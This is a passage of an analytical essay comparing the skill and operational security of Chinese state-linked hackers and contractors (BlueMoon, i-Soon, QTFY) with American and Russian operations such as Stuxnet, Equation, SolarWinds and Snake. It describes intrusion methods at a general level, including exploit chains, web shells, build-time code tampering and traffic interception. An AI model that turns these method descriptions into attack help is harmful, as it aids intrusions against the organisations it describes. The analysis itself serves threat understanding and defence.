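Chinese groups have shared exploits for years, as they did with the Exchange flaws in 2021. Charrier and colleagues note that only the best-resourced groups used to have zero-days. More and more Chinese clusters now exploit a flaw around the time it becomes public, which suggests that developers are writing exploits faster and passing them on sooner.

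The clearest recent case is BlueMoon, an exploit kit for the Chrome browser that the security firm Proofpoint discovered in 2026. Martin (2026), in *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*, reports that at least four espionage groups used it within days of one another. The groups had different targets, malware and servers, but the kit's code was almost identical, down to the variable names. Proofpoint linked three of the groups to China, one of them only tentatively, and did not attribute the fourth.

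Another firm, Volexity, then found one more Chinese group using the kit, which had emailed Asian government offices about an imprisoned Hong Kong activist (Kapko, 2026, *Volexity spots another China-aligned threat group exploiting Chrome and Microsoft defects*). Volexity considers the kit's spread a sign of coordination among Chinese hackers. Proofpoint could not determine whether the state had distributed it, a contractor had sold it to several customers, or it had spread in some other way.

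BlueMoon also shows that a zero-day may reveal little about who discovered the flaw. The kit combined two flaws in Chrome with one in Windows. Developers had already repaired the two browser flaws in Chromium, the public code on which Chrome is built, but the repair took about four weeks to reach users. Proofpoint thinks the kit's author found the flaws by studying the repair. A Proofpoint researcher says in CyberScoop's *Chinese espionage groups swarm to exploit triple-link chain of zero-days* that the flaws then "effectively functioned as zero-days".

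The kit's author therefore probably discovered at most one of the three flaws. Turning a public fix into a working attack within four weeks took skill, though it may not now. The groups that used the kit needed much less skill. Their attacks peaked on 2 and 3 September, just before Chrome's update arrived, and they often set up their servers the same day as the attack. The last step downloaded a file with a common tool, which gave security software several chances to detect the attack.

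That carelessness may have been sensible, because the exploit was about to lose most of its value. Chinese groups also favor speed with flaws that are already public. In December 2025 two of them were exploiting React2Shell, a serious flaw in web software, within about two days of its disclosure. According to Ward's *China-linked hackers targeting UK infrastructure within days of vulnerabilities being exposed*, CrowdStrike believes the groups keep people and resources ready for this. Microsoft's *Silk Typhoon targeting IT supply chain* (2025) describes a Chinese group that scans the internet for vulnerable devices and quickly attacks those it finds.

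This is better evidence of a well-organised supply of tools than of the operators' skill. Sharing tools also makes them more likely to be detected, because five groups using the same tools give defenders five times as many chances to find them.

### Edge devices, phones and browsers

Some zero-days are much harder to find and use than others, and many of the known Chinese ones seem to be among the easier. Just over half of the zero-days Google attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances, and Chinese groups concentrated on these. Charrier and colleagues trace many such flaws to basic mistakes by the makers. For instance, a device may run a command that an attacker types into a web form because it doesn't check the input.

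Breaking into a phone or a browser usually takes more work. When someone opens a malicious page, one flaw may let the attacker run code, but only inside the sandbox, a closed-off part of the browser. The attacker needs a second flaw to get out and often a third to take control of the operating system. One chain that Google saw in 2025 used one flaw each in Chrome, the software for a phone's graphics chip, and Linux, which Android is built on. All three exploits have to work reliably on the victim's particular phone, and manufacturers keep adding protections.

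On that basis, the spyware vendors' 18 zero-days probably took more skill than China's 10. The type of product is only a rough guide, though. Google also examined an attack on Samsung phones in which one flaw in the software that reads images, which the researchers called "quite shallow", was enough to reach all the photos and videos on the phone. By contrast, an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access device needed three flaws in sequence to gain complete control.

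Chinese groups also have good reason to choose edge devices whatever their ability, because a firewall can give access to a whole company, while a phone exploit usually gives a spy one person's messages. The difficult part of an operation may also come after the break-in. UNC3886's use of a flaw in Juniper routers adds one to China's total, but the count doesn't measure the group's skill at hiding in devices whose internal workings are secret.

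A count of edge-device zero-days is therefore better evidence of persistence and supply than of the ability to defeat the hardest defences. Regular use of phone or browser exploit chains built from flaws the hackers had found themselves would be stronger evidence of that ability. BlueMoon is a partial example because it was a complete browser chain but relied on already public fixes.

Even a browser exploit chain may be weaker evidence of human skill in 2026 than it was in 2020. BlueMoon's code contained comments that looked like exchanges with an AI tool. TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware* quotes Proofpoint: "A fully weaponized Chrome exploit chain has historically been a high-value, rare capability." Proofpoint suggested that AI might be lowering the cost of developing one.

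### The 393 days

Time undetected seems to measure stealth more directly. The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery, of 14 days for all intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that these Chinese hackers hide 28 times as well as everyone else.

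The 393-day figure is a mean, so a few very long intrusions can raise it. They would barely affect the median, which is the middle value. For example, if five intrusions lasted 5, 10, 14, 30 and 1,000 days, the median would be 14 days and the mean about 212, though the attackers' skill would be the same.

The two figures also cover different kinds of cases. The 393 days come from a single campaign whose operators wanted to stay as long as possible. The 14 days cover every kind of attacker, including extortionists, who soon reveal themselves by demanding money. Their short time undetected doesn't mean they failed to hide, because they no longer needed to once they were ready to demand payment.

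Mandiant's median for espionage alone, 122 days, is a better comparison. (Mandiant gives the same figure for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs.) Using it reduces the gap from 28 times to about three times, though this still compares a mean with a median. The espionage cases probably also include some of the BRICKSTORM intrusions. A fair test would compare the median for BRICKSTORM with the median for other countries' espionage.

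The BRICKSTORM figure may even be too low, because many of the logs that Yoder and colleagues needed were gone. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, and an investigator who can't find the start of an intrusion can establish only its minimum length. Average dwell times also leave out the best-hidden intrusions, which nobody has discovered.

Much of the difference is probably due to where the intruders hid. The overall median had been 11 days a year earlier, and Mandiant attributes the increase largely to long intrusions, often by attackers who had established themselves in edge devices. The BRICKSTORM operators stayed in networks about as long as APT1 had, despite better defences, mainly because they chose machines that those defences didn't cover.

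## Leaks, indictments and operator mistakes

Investigators find most of their evidence on victims' machines. It shows what the hackers did, but rarely who employed them, what they earned or how they paid for their servers. Leaked company files and American court papers provide some of these details, and they make Chinese hacking look much less impressive than the Fortinet or BRICKSTORM break-ins do. Because these documents mostly concern contractors, they are better evidence of typical quality than of peak capability.

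### The i-Soon files

In February 2024 somebody posted several hundred internal files from the contractor i-Soon on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody has publicly established who did it. The files included contracts, sales brochures and years of messages between employees.

Much of i-Soon's work was cheap. The New York Times found that a local government in south-western China paid less than $15,000 for access to a private website of the Vietnamese traffic police. In the messages, employees complained about low pay. American prosecutors later said that i-Soon charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and at times had more than 100 employees, according to TechRepublic's *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network*.

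These prices limit how carefully a company can work. Suppose i-Soon paid each of 100 employees $10,000 a year, which is probably too low. If it sold only inboxes, it would have to sell 100 a year at the lowest price, or 14 at the highest, just to cover their wages. A company in that position can't easily spend months studying one manufacturer's firewall to reach a single victim, as UNC3886 seems to have done.

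The tools that prosecutors describe suit this kind of business. i-Soon sold software for phishing and cracking passwords, and trained police employees to hack by themselves. One product let customers take over a Twitter account by sending the victim a link. If the victim opened it, the customer could get past the account's security and post, delete or forward messages. This is useful to a police ministry that wants to watch and discredit critics abroad, but it depends on the victim making a mistake.

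Ordinary tools were often enough to reach serious intelligence targets. Prosecutors name the foreign ministries of several Asian governments among the victims of i-Soon and the hackers around it, so a badly paid contractor with phishing software could apparently reach a foreign ministry.

The evidence from Knownsec, a larger Beijing security company, is much weaker. In November 2025 reports described a leak of more than 12,000 of its documents, which supposedly included lists of foreign targets and malware for all the common operating systems. If they are genuine, Knownsec was better equipped than i-Soon. But the files soon disappeared from GitHub, and few outsiders seem to have examined more than a sample. The most striking claims are about huge collections of stolen foreign data, and these could come from someone trying to sell the files or from the company's boasting to customers. Until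 someone authenticates the documents, they are a poor basis for judging how good Chinese contractors are.

### The charges of March 2025

A little over a year after the i-Soon leak, the United States charged eight i-Soon employees, two officers of the Ministry of Public Security and two members of APT27, a Chinese hacking group. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* alleges that the police ministry or the MSS sometimes paid the hackers to target a particular victim, but that in many other cases they broke into any vulnerable computer they could find and then searched it for something to sell.

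According to the prosecutors, working this way produced more victims and left more computers open to other intruders. It also produced a lot of stolen information that the Chinese government didn't want, which the hackers sold to someone else. i-Soon allegedly offered its goods to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries.

The charges match the leaked files, which supports the files' authenticity, although American investigators could also have read the leak. The charges are still allegations, and all twelve defendants were at large when the department announced them. Prosecutors were also arguing a case when they called the business "largely indiscriminate".

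The two APT27 members, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, make it harder to dismiss the whole market as second-rate. They allegedly sold stolen data for years through i-Soon and other companies, and their targets included American defence contractors and the US Treasury. The market evidently served customers who wanted a finance ministry hacked as well as those who wanted cheap access to an inbox.

Contractors can also work to precise orders. In a separate case, the US Department of Justice accuses Xu, a contract hacker arrested with Italian help, of breaking into American universities that were researching COVID-19. Prosecutors say that on 19 February 2020 he told an officer of the Shanghai State Security Bureau, part of the MSS, that he had got into a university in Texas, and that three days later the officer told him which virologists' and immunologists' mailboxes to open.

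### How the FBI traced QTFY

A group called QTFY made the best-documented mistakes. In August 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the seizure of internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter (*Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China State-Sponsored*, 2026). The department says QTFY's members worked for a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and tried to break into them. QTRouter sent its users' traffic through hijacked home devices, rented servers and commercial proxy services, so that attacks appeared to come from near the victim.

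The Bureau, a Canadian news site, reports from the FBI affidavit that in August 2019 the hackers twice tried to exploit a known flaw in a remote-access device that protected a NASA server. NASA had already installed the fix, so both attempts failed, but the FBI now had an internet address. Subscriber records showed that somebody had leased it through an account registered to a man in Changsha and linked to two Gmail addresses. Tom's Hardware's *US Justice Department seizes domains it says Chinese state-sponsored hackers used* adds that the FBI found a Chinese phone number.

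Search warrants then led the FBI to five connected Google accounts. Some shared recovery addresses, which Google uses when someone forgets a password, and Google's tracking cookies showed that the same person was using several of the accounts. They also contained years of complaints from organisations that QTFY had attacked from rented servers. In August 2020, an Ohio medical centre wrote that attacking healthcare in a pandemic was wrong.

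In February 2022 the group paid $85.70 through PayPal to register one of the domains, using a debit card from the Agricultural Bank of China and an internet address in Jiangsu, the province that includes Nanjing. That November it paid $43.83 for another, this time through an internet address in Taiwan. The change did little to hide the link to China, because the account and payment records still contained a Chinese name, home address, mobile number and bank card. Such payments also gave prosecutors legal grounds to seize the domains, because American law allows the government to confiscate property bought with money sent into the country to promote certain crimes, including hacking.

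*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, the NSA and CNMF, a unit of US Cyber Command, lists further traces that QTFY left. The group used the letters "qt" in its products, domains and a Gmail address, and one domain contained the company's name. It left three parts of a platform for controlling hijacked devices in open web directories, where anyone who found the address could view them. When it moved QScan to a new domain in December 2025, it kept the old server names, much as the operators of LapDogs had reused file names and port numbers.

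*China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) also points out a design flaw. QTFY had written fixed domain names into both platforms, so a court could disrupt them by ordering the names seized. Volt Typhoon had avoided this kind of weakness when it built Silent Train.

### What the careless group achieved

QTFY did harm even though it was easy to identify. QScan carried code for more than 200 attacks, and on one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. The group had kept results from nearly a decade of scanning, so when a new flaw became public, it could look up who was likely to have it. In May 2024 the group exploited a flaw in Check Point security gateways within days of its disclosure and stole data from more than 300 organisations.

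Four months later the group used zero-days in an Ivanti product to get into three Department of Energy laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and an American maker of security devices. By then the FBI had known about the group's Google accounts for more than three years. The mistakes helped the FBI identify the hackers but did not keep them out of laboratories that any first-rate service would want to reach.

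It is unclear how much of this success reflects QTFY's own ability. The group bought and sold exploits on Chinese freelance networks. It also played the attacker in exercises that test the defences of Chinese infrastructure. The FBI, NSA and CNMF note that it began using the Ivanti flaws directly after one of these exercises. Its members may have found the flaws while preparing, got them from another participant, or bought them.

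Some public accounts overstate the group's success. The US Department of Justice names NASA and the Senate among the victims of QTFY's "computer intrusion activity", and several headlines said that the hackers had broken into them. But the NASA attempts described in the affidavit failed, and so, according to the advisory, did the one Senate attempt it lists. Defense One's *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (2026) notes that the court filing does not claim that every attack succeeded. Of the 23 entries in the advisory's timeline, eight end with a failed attempt to get in. The agencies chose these entries as a sample, so they don't give a failure rate, but they do show that a list of famous targets is a bad guide to a group's skill.

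QTFY also mattered because other Chinese hackers could use its ready-made service to find targets and hide. Lumen, which had tracked its network for about a year, therefore called the operator an "infrastructure quartermaster". The customers included the MSS and, according to Uren, the PLA. One MSS unit that did business with QTFY had also dealt with a firm linked to Salt Typhoon, and another had signed two contracts with i-Soon. So the careless contractors in the court papers shared customers with some of the hackers who most worried Western officials.

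### Many groups behind one flaw

The Exchange intrusions of 2021 were careless on a larger scale. At least five Chinese clusters were involved, and some of them scanned the internet for any vulnerable server instead of choosing their victims. Intruders often left behind a web shell, a small script that lets anyone who finds it and gets past its password run commands on the server. Many owners installed Microsoft's fix but didn't remove these scripts. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete them from hundreds of American servers.

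The scanning groups broke into many organisations that probably held nothing of interest to Beijing, and left them exposed to criminals. They also made it much harder for the careful groups to stay unnoticed, because everyone looks for traces of a flaw that has been used to break into tens of thousands of servers. But if the scanning groups knew a fix was about to arrive, a final rush made sense for them, as it did for the users of the BlueMoon exploit kit.

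Vanderlee reports that governments and international organisations in North America, Europe and Asia also condemned the campaign in coordinated statements that July, a response she describes as unprecedented. A service that wanted the contents of a few hundred mailboxes would have had little reason to provoke such condemnation.

Something similar happened four years later with SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents within an organisation. In July 2025, Microsoft found at least three China-based groups exploiting vulnerable SharePoint servers, and the security firm Eye Security estimated that the attacks had compromised more than 400 systems, according to Axios' *Beijing's hackers are playing the long game*. Nobody has said how many of those systems the China-based groups compromised.

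The SharePoint intruders stole machine keys, the secrets a server uses to confirm that data it receives is genuine. The keys let them return after the owner had installed the fix, unless the owner also replaced the keys by hand, which few administrators normally do. Storm-0558 had used a stolen key similarly against Microsoft's cloud, with far greater reach but against far fewer victims. The planners of the SharePoint attacks knew how to keep access, but with so many victims they could hardly expect to keep the attacks secret.

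Hackers can attack many victims and still choose them deliberately. In early 2020 APT41 attacked more than 75 of Mandiant's customers in 20 countries through flaws in network equipment and management software. Vanderlee notes that the group sent its Cisco exploits only to Cisco devices, so it had apparently made a list of targets before it started. Victim counts are therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than QTFY's open directories.

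### Why quality varies so much

Payment is the most obvious cause. A contractor who sells an inbox earns money by breaking into it and loses little if the victim finds out after the sale, so he has no strong reason to spend another month making the intrusion harder to detect. The Chinese state suffers the later consequences, such as a lost source of information or a diplomatic quarrel. A buyer could require stealth in the contract, and an MSS officer who directs a contractor as closely as Xu's allegedly did might insist on it. This is much harder when the contractor steals first and looks for a buyer afterwards.

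Having many buyers makes the problem worse. A provincial bureau that competes with others for results may accept whatever a contractor offers without asking how he got it. If one bureau rejects a careless contractor, he can try another. The many bureaus that allegedly dealt with i-Soon would have struggled to enforce a common standard even if they had agreed on one.

Chinese groups also pass on good exploits more easily than careful habits. A group that receives working code for a zero-day can break into a well-defended target the same day, but its members must still learn to clear logs and keep a company's name out of its domains. QTFY's use of the Ivanti flaws fits this pattern, whoever found them. The pattern also explains why an investigator may see brilliant and clumsy work in the same intrusion.

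Finally, Chinese hackers have had less and less to fear from exposure. Vanderlee compared what happened after investigators or prosecutors named four Chinese groups. APT1 seems to have stopped after its exposure in 2014, and APT3 after its exposure in 2017. Mandiant lost sight of APT10 for about two years after an indictment in 2018, and then the group resumed. After the charges against APT41 in September 2020, Mandiant saw only a lull, and the group was active again by the following summer. Four cases is a small sample, and a group that seems to have stopped may only have changed its tools. But the pauses got shorter, and Volt Typhoon also recovered quickly in 2024.

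Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, seems to have been even less deterred. The FBI dismantled its network of hijacked devices, Raptor Train, in September 2024. The US Treasury sanctioned the company four months later, and Britain did so in December 2025. Yet in October 2026 the FBI seized seven more domains, which hackers working for the company had used to run a scanning tool, Microscan, and a phishing tool, FishHub. The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains* reports that the company's tools had remained accessible after the first operation. According to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026), FishHub was running as late as March 2026, and investigators confirmed about 20 Taiwanese universities as victims.

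The company has denied the accusations. If they are true, it had little reason to hide its activity better. Three of the seven domains began with "98ai", so a defender who knew one might well have looked for the others. Even the new seizure may have only a temporary effect, because the operators could restore the service with other domains or hosts, as CircleID's *US Seizes Seven Domains Linked to Alleged Chinese Cyber Espionage Operation* points out.

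Some companies linked to the hackers advertise their abilities. Axios reports that researchers at the security firm SentinelOne found more than ten patents connected with Silk Typhoon, the group best known for the Exchange hacks. They covered methods for examining phones and routers and for decrypting hard drives. A company that wants contracts has good reasons to file patents, but patents are public and name their owner. Such companies seem to care more about winning business than about staying anonymous.

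Xu's arrest shows that a contractor can still be detained if he travels to certain countries. But an American indictment poses little danger to a hacker who stays in China, and his employer may not mind it.

### Norway's forecast

In its assessment for 2026, the Norwegian Police Security Service expects commercial security firms and "individuals who are not trained intelligence personnel" to carry out more operations for Chinese services, according to ITPro's *Security expert warns Salt Typhoon is becoming 'more dangerous'*. If the service is right, Western investigators will probably see more mistakes like those in the QTFY case.

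Intelligence training matters more for operational security than for breaking in, so the Norwegian assessment does not imply that Chinese hackers will become worse at hacking. Someone can be excellent at finding software flaws without knowing how to rent a server under a false identity. The assessment also covers human spying, such as consultants who approach people for information, so some of the untrained individuals may never use a hacking tool.

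The forecast is therefore about the average discipline of the people who work for China. It could be right even if a few MSS or PLA teams keep improving, and even if average technical skill rises.

### From careless to weak

People who doubt that China belongs among the best services can cite all these cases. They might argue that a first-rate service would not pay for its servers with a traceable bank card or let five groups exploit the same flaw until it was no longer useful. There are several good replies, but their strength depends on the kind of mistake.

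Noisy hacking can be a reasonable choice. If Beijing expects a denunciation, a few seized domains and no arrests, it may prefer 300 quick break-ins to ten quiet ones. Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* (2026) reports that experts took the QTFY case as evidence that Chinese hacking is growing in scale and persistence. One of them, former White House official Lauryn Williams, thought China was "doubling down" on its strategy. Uren also stresses how useful these networks have been. Raptor Train lasted for more than four years before the FBI disrupted it, and a sister network of the KV-botnet has more than doubled in size since late 2023.

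But a choice has to save or gain something, and not every mistake did:

| What the operators did | What they may have gained | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked hundreds or thousands of servers at once | Many victims before owners installed the fix | Wide attention, and a flaw that soon lost its value |
| Used ordinary email accounts and bank cards | Convenience, with no false identities to maintain | Names, an address and a legal route to the domains |
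| Kept old server names on a new domain | Less work when moving | An easy link between the old network and the new one |
| Left tools in open web directories | Nothing obvious | A view of how the platform worked |

The first of these can be sound strategy. The others look more like laziness, which isn't a sign of skill even if low penalties may encourage it. A false identity for renting servers costs far less than a zero-day, so a well-run service would normally pay for the false identity.

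The argument that contractors are not China's best teams is almost certainly true of i-Soon, whose chat logs are no guide to whoever wrote UNC3886's implants, but it is less convincing as a general rule. According to Axios, Silk Typhoon uses zero-days and has links to at least three private companies, and the Pentagon attributes Salt Typhoon to a security firm. Some of China's most successful hackers are therefore contractors or work very closely with them, so an investigator can't disregard a mistake merely because a private employee made it.

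The Chinese hackers whom prosecutors can name are also not a representative sample. If there were 50 careful teams and 50 careless ones, and investigators could identify the employers of 10% of the careful teams and 60% of the careless ones, they could name five careful teams and 30 careless ones. About 86% of the teams in the court files would be careless, although only half of all teams are. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the bias must run in this direction, because an indictment requires proof of who did the hacking.

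The i-Soon leak is less open to this objection. Investigators learned about the company's pay and prices from its leaked internal files, not from a mistake its hackers made in an operation. Unhappy employees or weak internal security may make some companies more likely to leak than others, but a leak can expose a careful team as easily as a careless one. Still, i-Soon is only one company, and doubts about the Knownsec documents leave no reliable second case to compare it with.

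These replies show that the evidence of carelessness need not count against China's best teams. They are a weaker defence of typical quality and of consistency between teams, because contractors with bad habits are part of the Chinese effort even if better teams exist. If the average Chinese operation runs through companies like these, the court papers give a roughly accurate picture of it, though they overrepresent careless operators.

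Low-level carelessness can also harm the most capable teams. QTRouter's users left distinctive browser identifiers, and the American agencies concluded from these that Chinese government personnel had been using the network in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan. These officials may have been careful themselves, but they relied on a network whose builder paid for its domains with his own bank card.

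How far this harm reaches depends on how much the best teams share with other groups. The BRICKSTORM intruders apparently guarded against this problem by not using any control-server domain against more than one known victim. Storm-0558 was less well protected in 2023, when it lost its earlier network and had to use servers that investigators could identify. A top Chinese team can avoid most of the risk by building its own tools and relays, but it then gives up much of the convenience of buying from contractors.

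## How the best Western and Russian operations compare

The traceable bank cards and open directories in the Chinese cases are less damning because rival services make similar mistakes. Russian officers have carried evidence of their employer into a foreign country, and the NSA has lost some of its best tools. A comparison therefore has to include the other services' failures as well as their best operations.

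The public evidence about American hacking is also older. It mostly concerns tools built before 2017, while the most impressive Chinese intrusions took place after 2020.

### American and allied operations

Stuxnet is probably still the most difficult publicly known hacking operation. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel built it together, though neither has admitted it. It attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB sticks. It used four zero-days in Windows and carried digital signatures made with keys stolen from two hardware companies. Once it reached the right Siemens controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while replaying normal readings to the control room, which required its developers to understand the plant as well as the computers.

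An early version of Stuxnet was in use by 2007, and no security company identified the worm until June 2010. By then it had spread to many thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz, which made its discovery much more likely.

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) connects Stuxnet to the Equation Group. In 2008 the group made a worm called Fanny, which used two zero-days that Stuxnet's developers later added to their own worm. Some of the first computers that Stuxnet infected also seem to have had Equation malware. Kaspersky concluded that the two teams were the same or worked closely together. An unnamed former NSA employee told Reuters that the agency had developed Equation's malware, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group.

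Fanny could map networks that had no internet connection. It created a hidden area on a USB stick and stored information there about each isolated computer it reached. When someone later plugged the stick into an infected computer that was online, Fanny sent the information to its operators. They could send commands back the same way.

Equation's hard-drive module was harder still to build. It replaced the drive's firmware using undocumented commands, in a different sequence for each brand. The version apparently compiled in 2010 covered six categories of drive, and the 2013 version covered twelve. The module also created a hidden storage area on the disk. Kaspersky explained in a separate article that security software could not reliably detect the change, because the altered firmware would have handled any request to read it.

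Equation used this module on only a few victims, but Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group overall and thought there had probably been tens of thousands over the years. The group usually began with a small implant, mainly to check whether it had reached the right person. If it had, the operators installed something more powerful, and if not, they removed the implant. By contrast, the Chinese groups that scanned for Exchange servers in 2021 often left their web shells behind for anyone to find.

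Kaspersky traced Equation's activity back to at least 2001, so the group had operated for about 14 years before anyone described it publicly. Researchers discovered it partly by luck, while studying another piece of malware, Regin, on a computer in the Middle East that at least five other hacking groups had infected. One module on the computer did not belong to Regin, and it led them to Equation.

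Symantec's *Regin* (2015) describes a spying tool that loads in six stages, each of which decrypts the next. Only the first is plainly visible on the infected computer, and Symantec never obtained the program that installed it. The operators could add modules for a particular victim. One module, which required specialist knowledge of telephone networks, collected the administrative traffic of the equipment that controls mobile-phone base stations. Salt Typhoon's operators wanted similar access but mostly used functions already built into the routers. Regin is more impressive as engineering, although Salt Typhoon apparently reached far more networks.

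Regin was in use by 2008, and Symantec began examining it in autumn 2013. Its origin is less certain than Equation's. The Conversation's *Introducing Regin, one of the most sophisticated espionage bugs ever discovered* mentions suspicion of a Western agency and says that Russia and Saudi Arabia had the most victims. Journalists working with Snowden's documents have since linked Regin to GCHQ's break-in at the Belgian telephone company Belgacom.

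A more recent campaign, Operation Triangulation, would be excellent evidence of American skill, but no one has shown that it was American. Kaspersky discovered it in 2023 on its own employees' iPhones after noticing odd traffic on the company's Wi-Fi. The attackers sent an invisible message that infected the phone without the owner touching anything. They used four zero-days and an undocumented feature of Apple's chips to defeat a protection built into the hardware. The oldest traces dated from 2019.

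No comparable Chinese attack on iPhones is publicly known. The FSB blamed the NSA for the campaign and said that Apple had helped, which Apple denied. Kaspersky did not name a country. Attributing the campaign to the NSA because it was so good would be circular, as would attributing the attacks on Cisco firewalls to China for the same reason, so neither campaign is strong evidence in this comparison.

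### Russian operations

The SVR's SolarWinds operation was difficult because the hackers had to alter a program while SolarWinds was building it. Their malware waited for a build to start, replaced one source code file with a doctored copy, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds' developers could therefore look at their code and see nothing wrong. The company signed the altered program and sent it out as a normal update.

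The SVR was inside SolarWinds by September 2019 at the latest, and the infected updates went out from March 2020. About 18,000 customers received the backdoor, but the hackers used it to go further into only nine American government agencies and about a hundred companies. On each computer, the backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks, then checked for security software before contacting its operators. Kevin Mandia's company discovered the operation in December 2020, after its staff questioned an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

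Chinese hackers had used this method before. In 2017 investigators found a backdoor in CCleaner, a popular program for tidying up computers, and several firms linked it to a Chinese group. More than two million computers had installed the infected version, but the hackers sent further malware to only about 40, most of them at technology and telephone companies. The SVR stayed hidden for longer and got into more important organisations, but both operations spread malware very widely and then pursued only a few of the victims.

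The FSB's Snake implant lasted much longer than either. The FSB started developing it in late 2003 and was using it soon afterwards. CISA's *Hunting Russian Intelligence “Snake” Malware* (2023), a joint advisory with other American and allied agencies, calls it the FSB's most sophisticated espionage tool. Versions for Windows, Mac and Linux could work together, and Snake had surprisingly few bugs for such complex code. The developers could replace one part, such as the method of communication, without rewriting the rest.

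The FSB's Snake malware sent stolen documents to Russia through other infected computers in more than 50 countries. Volt Typhoon's Silent Train used hijacked routers in a similar way, but Snake had been doing this for almost two decades. Each time security firms described Snake in public, the FSB changed it and kept using it.

Snake hid much better from its victims than from the American government, which had investigated it for nearly 20 years. The Justice Department says the government monitored FSB officers as they used Snake in their daily work at an office in Ryazan, south-east of Moscow. The FBI learned to decode Snake's messages, and in May 2023 it used this knowledge to send infected computers in the United States a command that made Snake overwrite parts of itself. This is indirect evidence of American skill, because the United States had apparently understood the FSB's best tool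 for years while the FSB was still using it.

The same FSB unit, which researchers call Turla, later used a method that depended less on good software. Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) describes attacks on foreign embassies in Moscow through the city's internet providers. When a diplomat's computer tested its connection, the provider's network sent it to a page like a hotel's Wi-Fi login page. The computer then probably showed a certificate error and offered a download disguised as Kaspersky antivirus software. If the diplomat installed it, the computer would trust websites controlled by the FSB, which could then read most of the diplomat's browsing.

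Working inside the provider also helped Turla hide. The malware addressed its messages to a real domain owned by DigiCert, a company that issues security certificates, and Turla intercepted them on the way. Someone checking the traffic would have seen a legitimate destination. The campaign had been running since at least 2024, and Microsoft observed it in February 2025.

The operation was clever, but Turla probably owed its position to Russia's lawful interception system. Any state with similar control over its telephone companies, including China, could do much the same at home. An embassy could largely avoid the problem by sending all its traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a network outside Russia. Microsoft described the malware's method of disguising text as "not a particularly sophisticated technique". Turla used its home advantage well, but the campaign reveals less than Snake does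 about what the FSB can do abroad.

Russia's most distinctive ability is sabotage. In December 2015 Sandworm, a GRU group, cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for up to six hours. Its operators had been in the companies' networks for at least six months. They took control of the engineers' computers and opened the circuit breakers one after another. They also damaged the devices that the companies needed to close the breakers remotely, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

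A year later Sandworm cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, using malware that could send commands directly to equipment in a substation. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the group had also tried to disable the devices that protect the equipment from damage, but had made an error in the code. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders stopped another attempt before it caused an outage, but that October the group caused one during Russian missile strikes.

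### How long each operation stayed hidden

The figures for Equation, Snake and BRICKSTORM are not comparable because they measure different things. Equation, a whole organisation, worked for 14 years before anyone described it. Snake, a single tool, stayed in use for nearly 20 years even though researchers exposed it several times. The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed inside each victim's network for an average of 393 days. SolarWinds is a closer match for BRICKSTORM, because the SVR was inside that company for at least 15 months before anyone noticed. Measured by time undetected inside a victim, the best Chinese and Russian teams are in the same range.

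No similar average exists for Equation's victims, but the group escaped public notice for longer than any Chinese group of comparable size is known to have done. This must be partly because far fewer security firms were looking for it than look for Chinese intruders.

### The failures of Western and Russian services

The worst known failure of American operational security was the loss of the NSA's hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction files from the Equation Group. It released more over the following months, and in April 2017 published a large collection that included EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month earlier, but many computers had not been updated.

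North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world in May 2017. The GRU used EternalBlue the following month in NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies in many countries. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, though Schneier thought they were probably Russian in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* (2021).

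The i-Soon leak caused far less damage than the NSA leak. The NSA leak is evidence that the agency's internal security was poor, but also that its tools were very good, because two other countries were able to use its exploits in worldwide attacks. The i-Soon files contained sales brochures for phishing software and complaints about pay.

Equation's developers also made smaller mistakes. They left code names in their software, and one file path included what seems to be a user name, "RMGREE5". One code name, GROK, also appeared in NSA documents published by the German magazine Der Spiegel. Kaspersky took control of about two dozen of the group's roughly 300 internet domains. Equation also tried its browser exploits on several users of Kaspersky's antivirus software, which blocked every attempt. Regin's operators often left parts of the tool behind when they tried to clean an infected computer.

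Unlike QTFY's, these mistakes didn't give investigators a home address, but they are the same kind of mistake as APT1's signed malware. A group can clearly do first-rate work and still leave a few careless strings in its code.

Russian mistakes have sometimes been worse. In April 2018 four GRU officers parked a rented car full of antennas beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague to break into its Wi-Fi. The MIVD, the Dutch service that now rates China level with the United States, caught them and sent them back to Russia. One officer had a receipt for a taxi from a GRU building to a Moscow airport, and a laptop in the car held traces of earlier operations in Switzerland and Malaysia.

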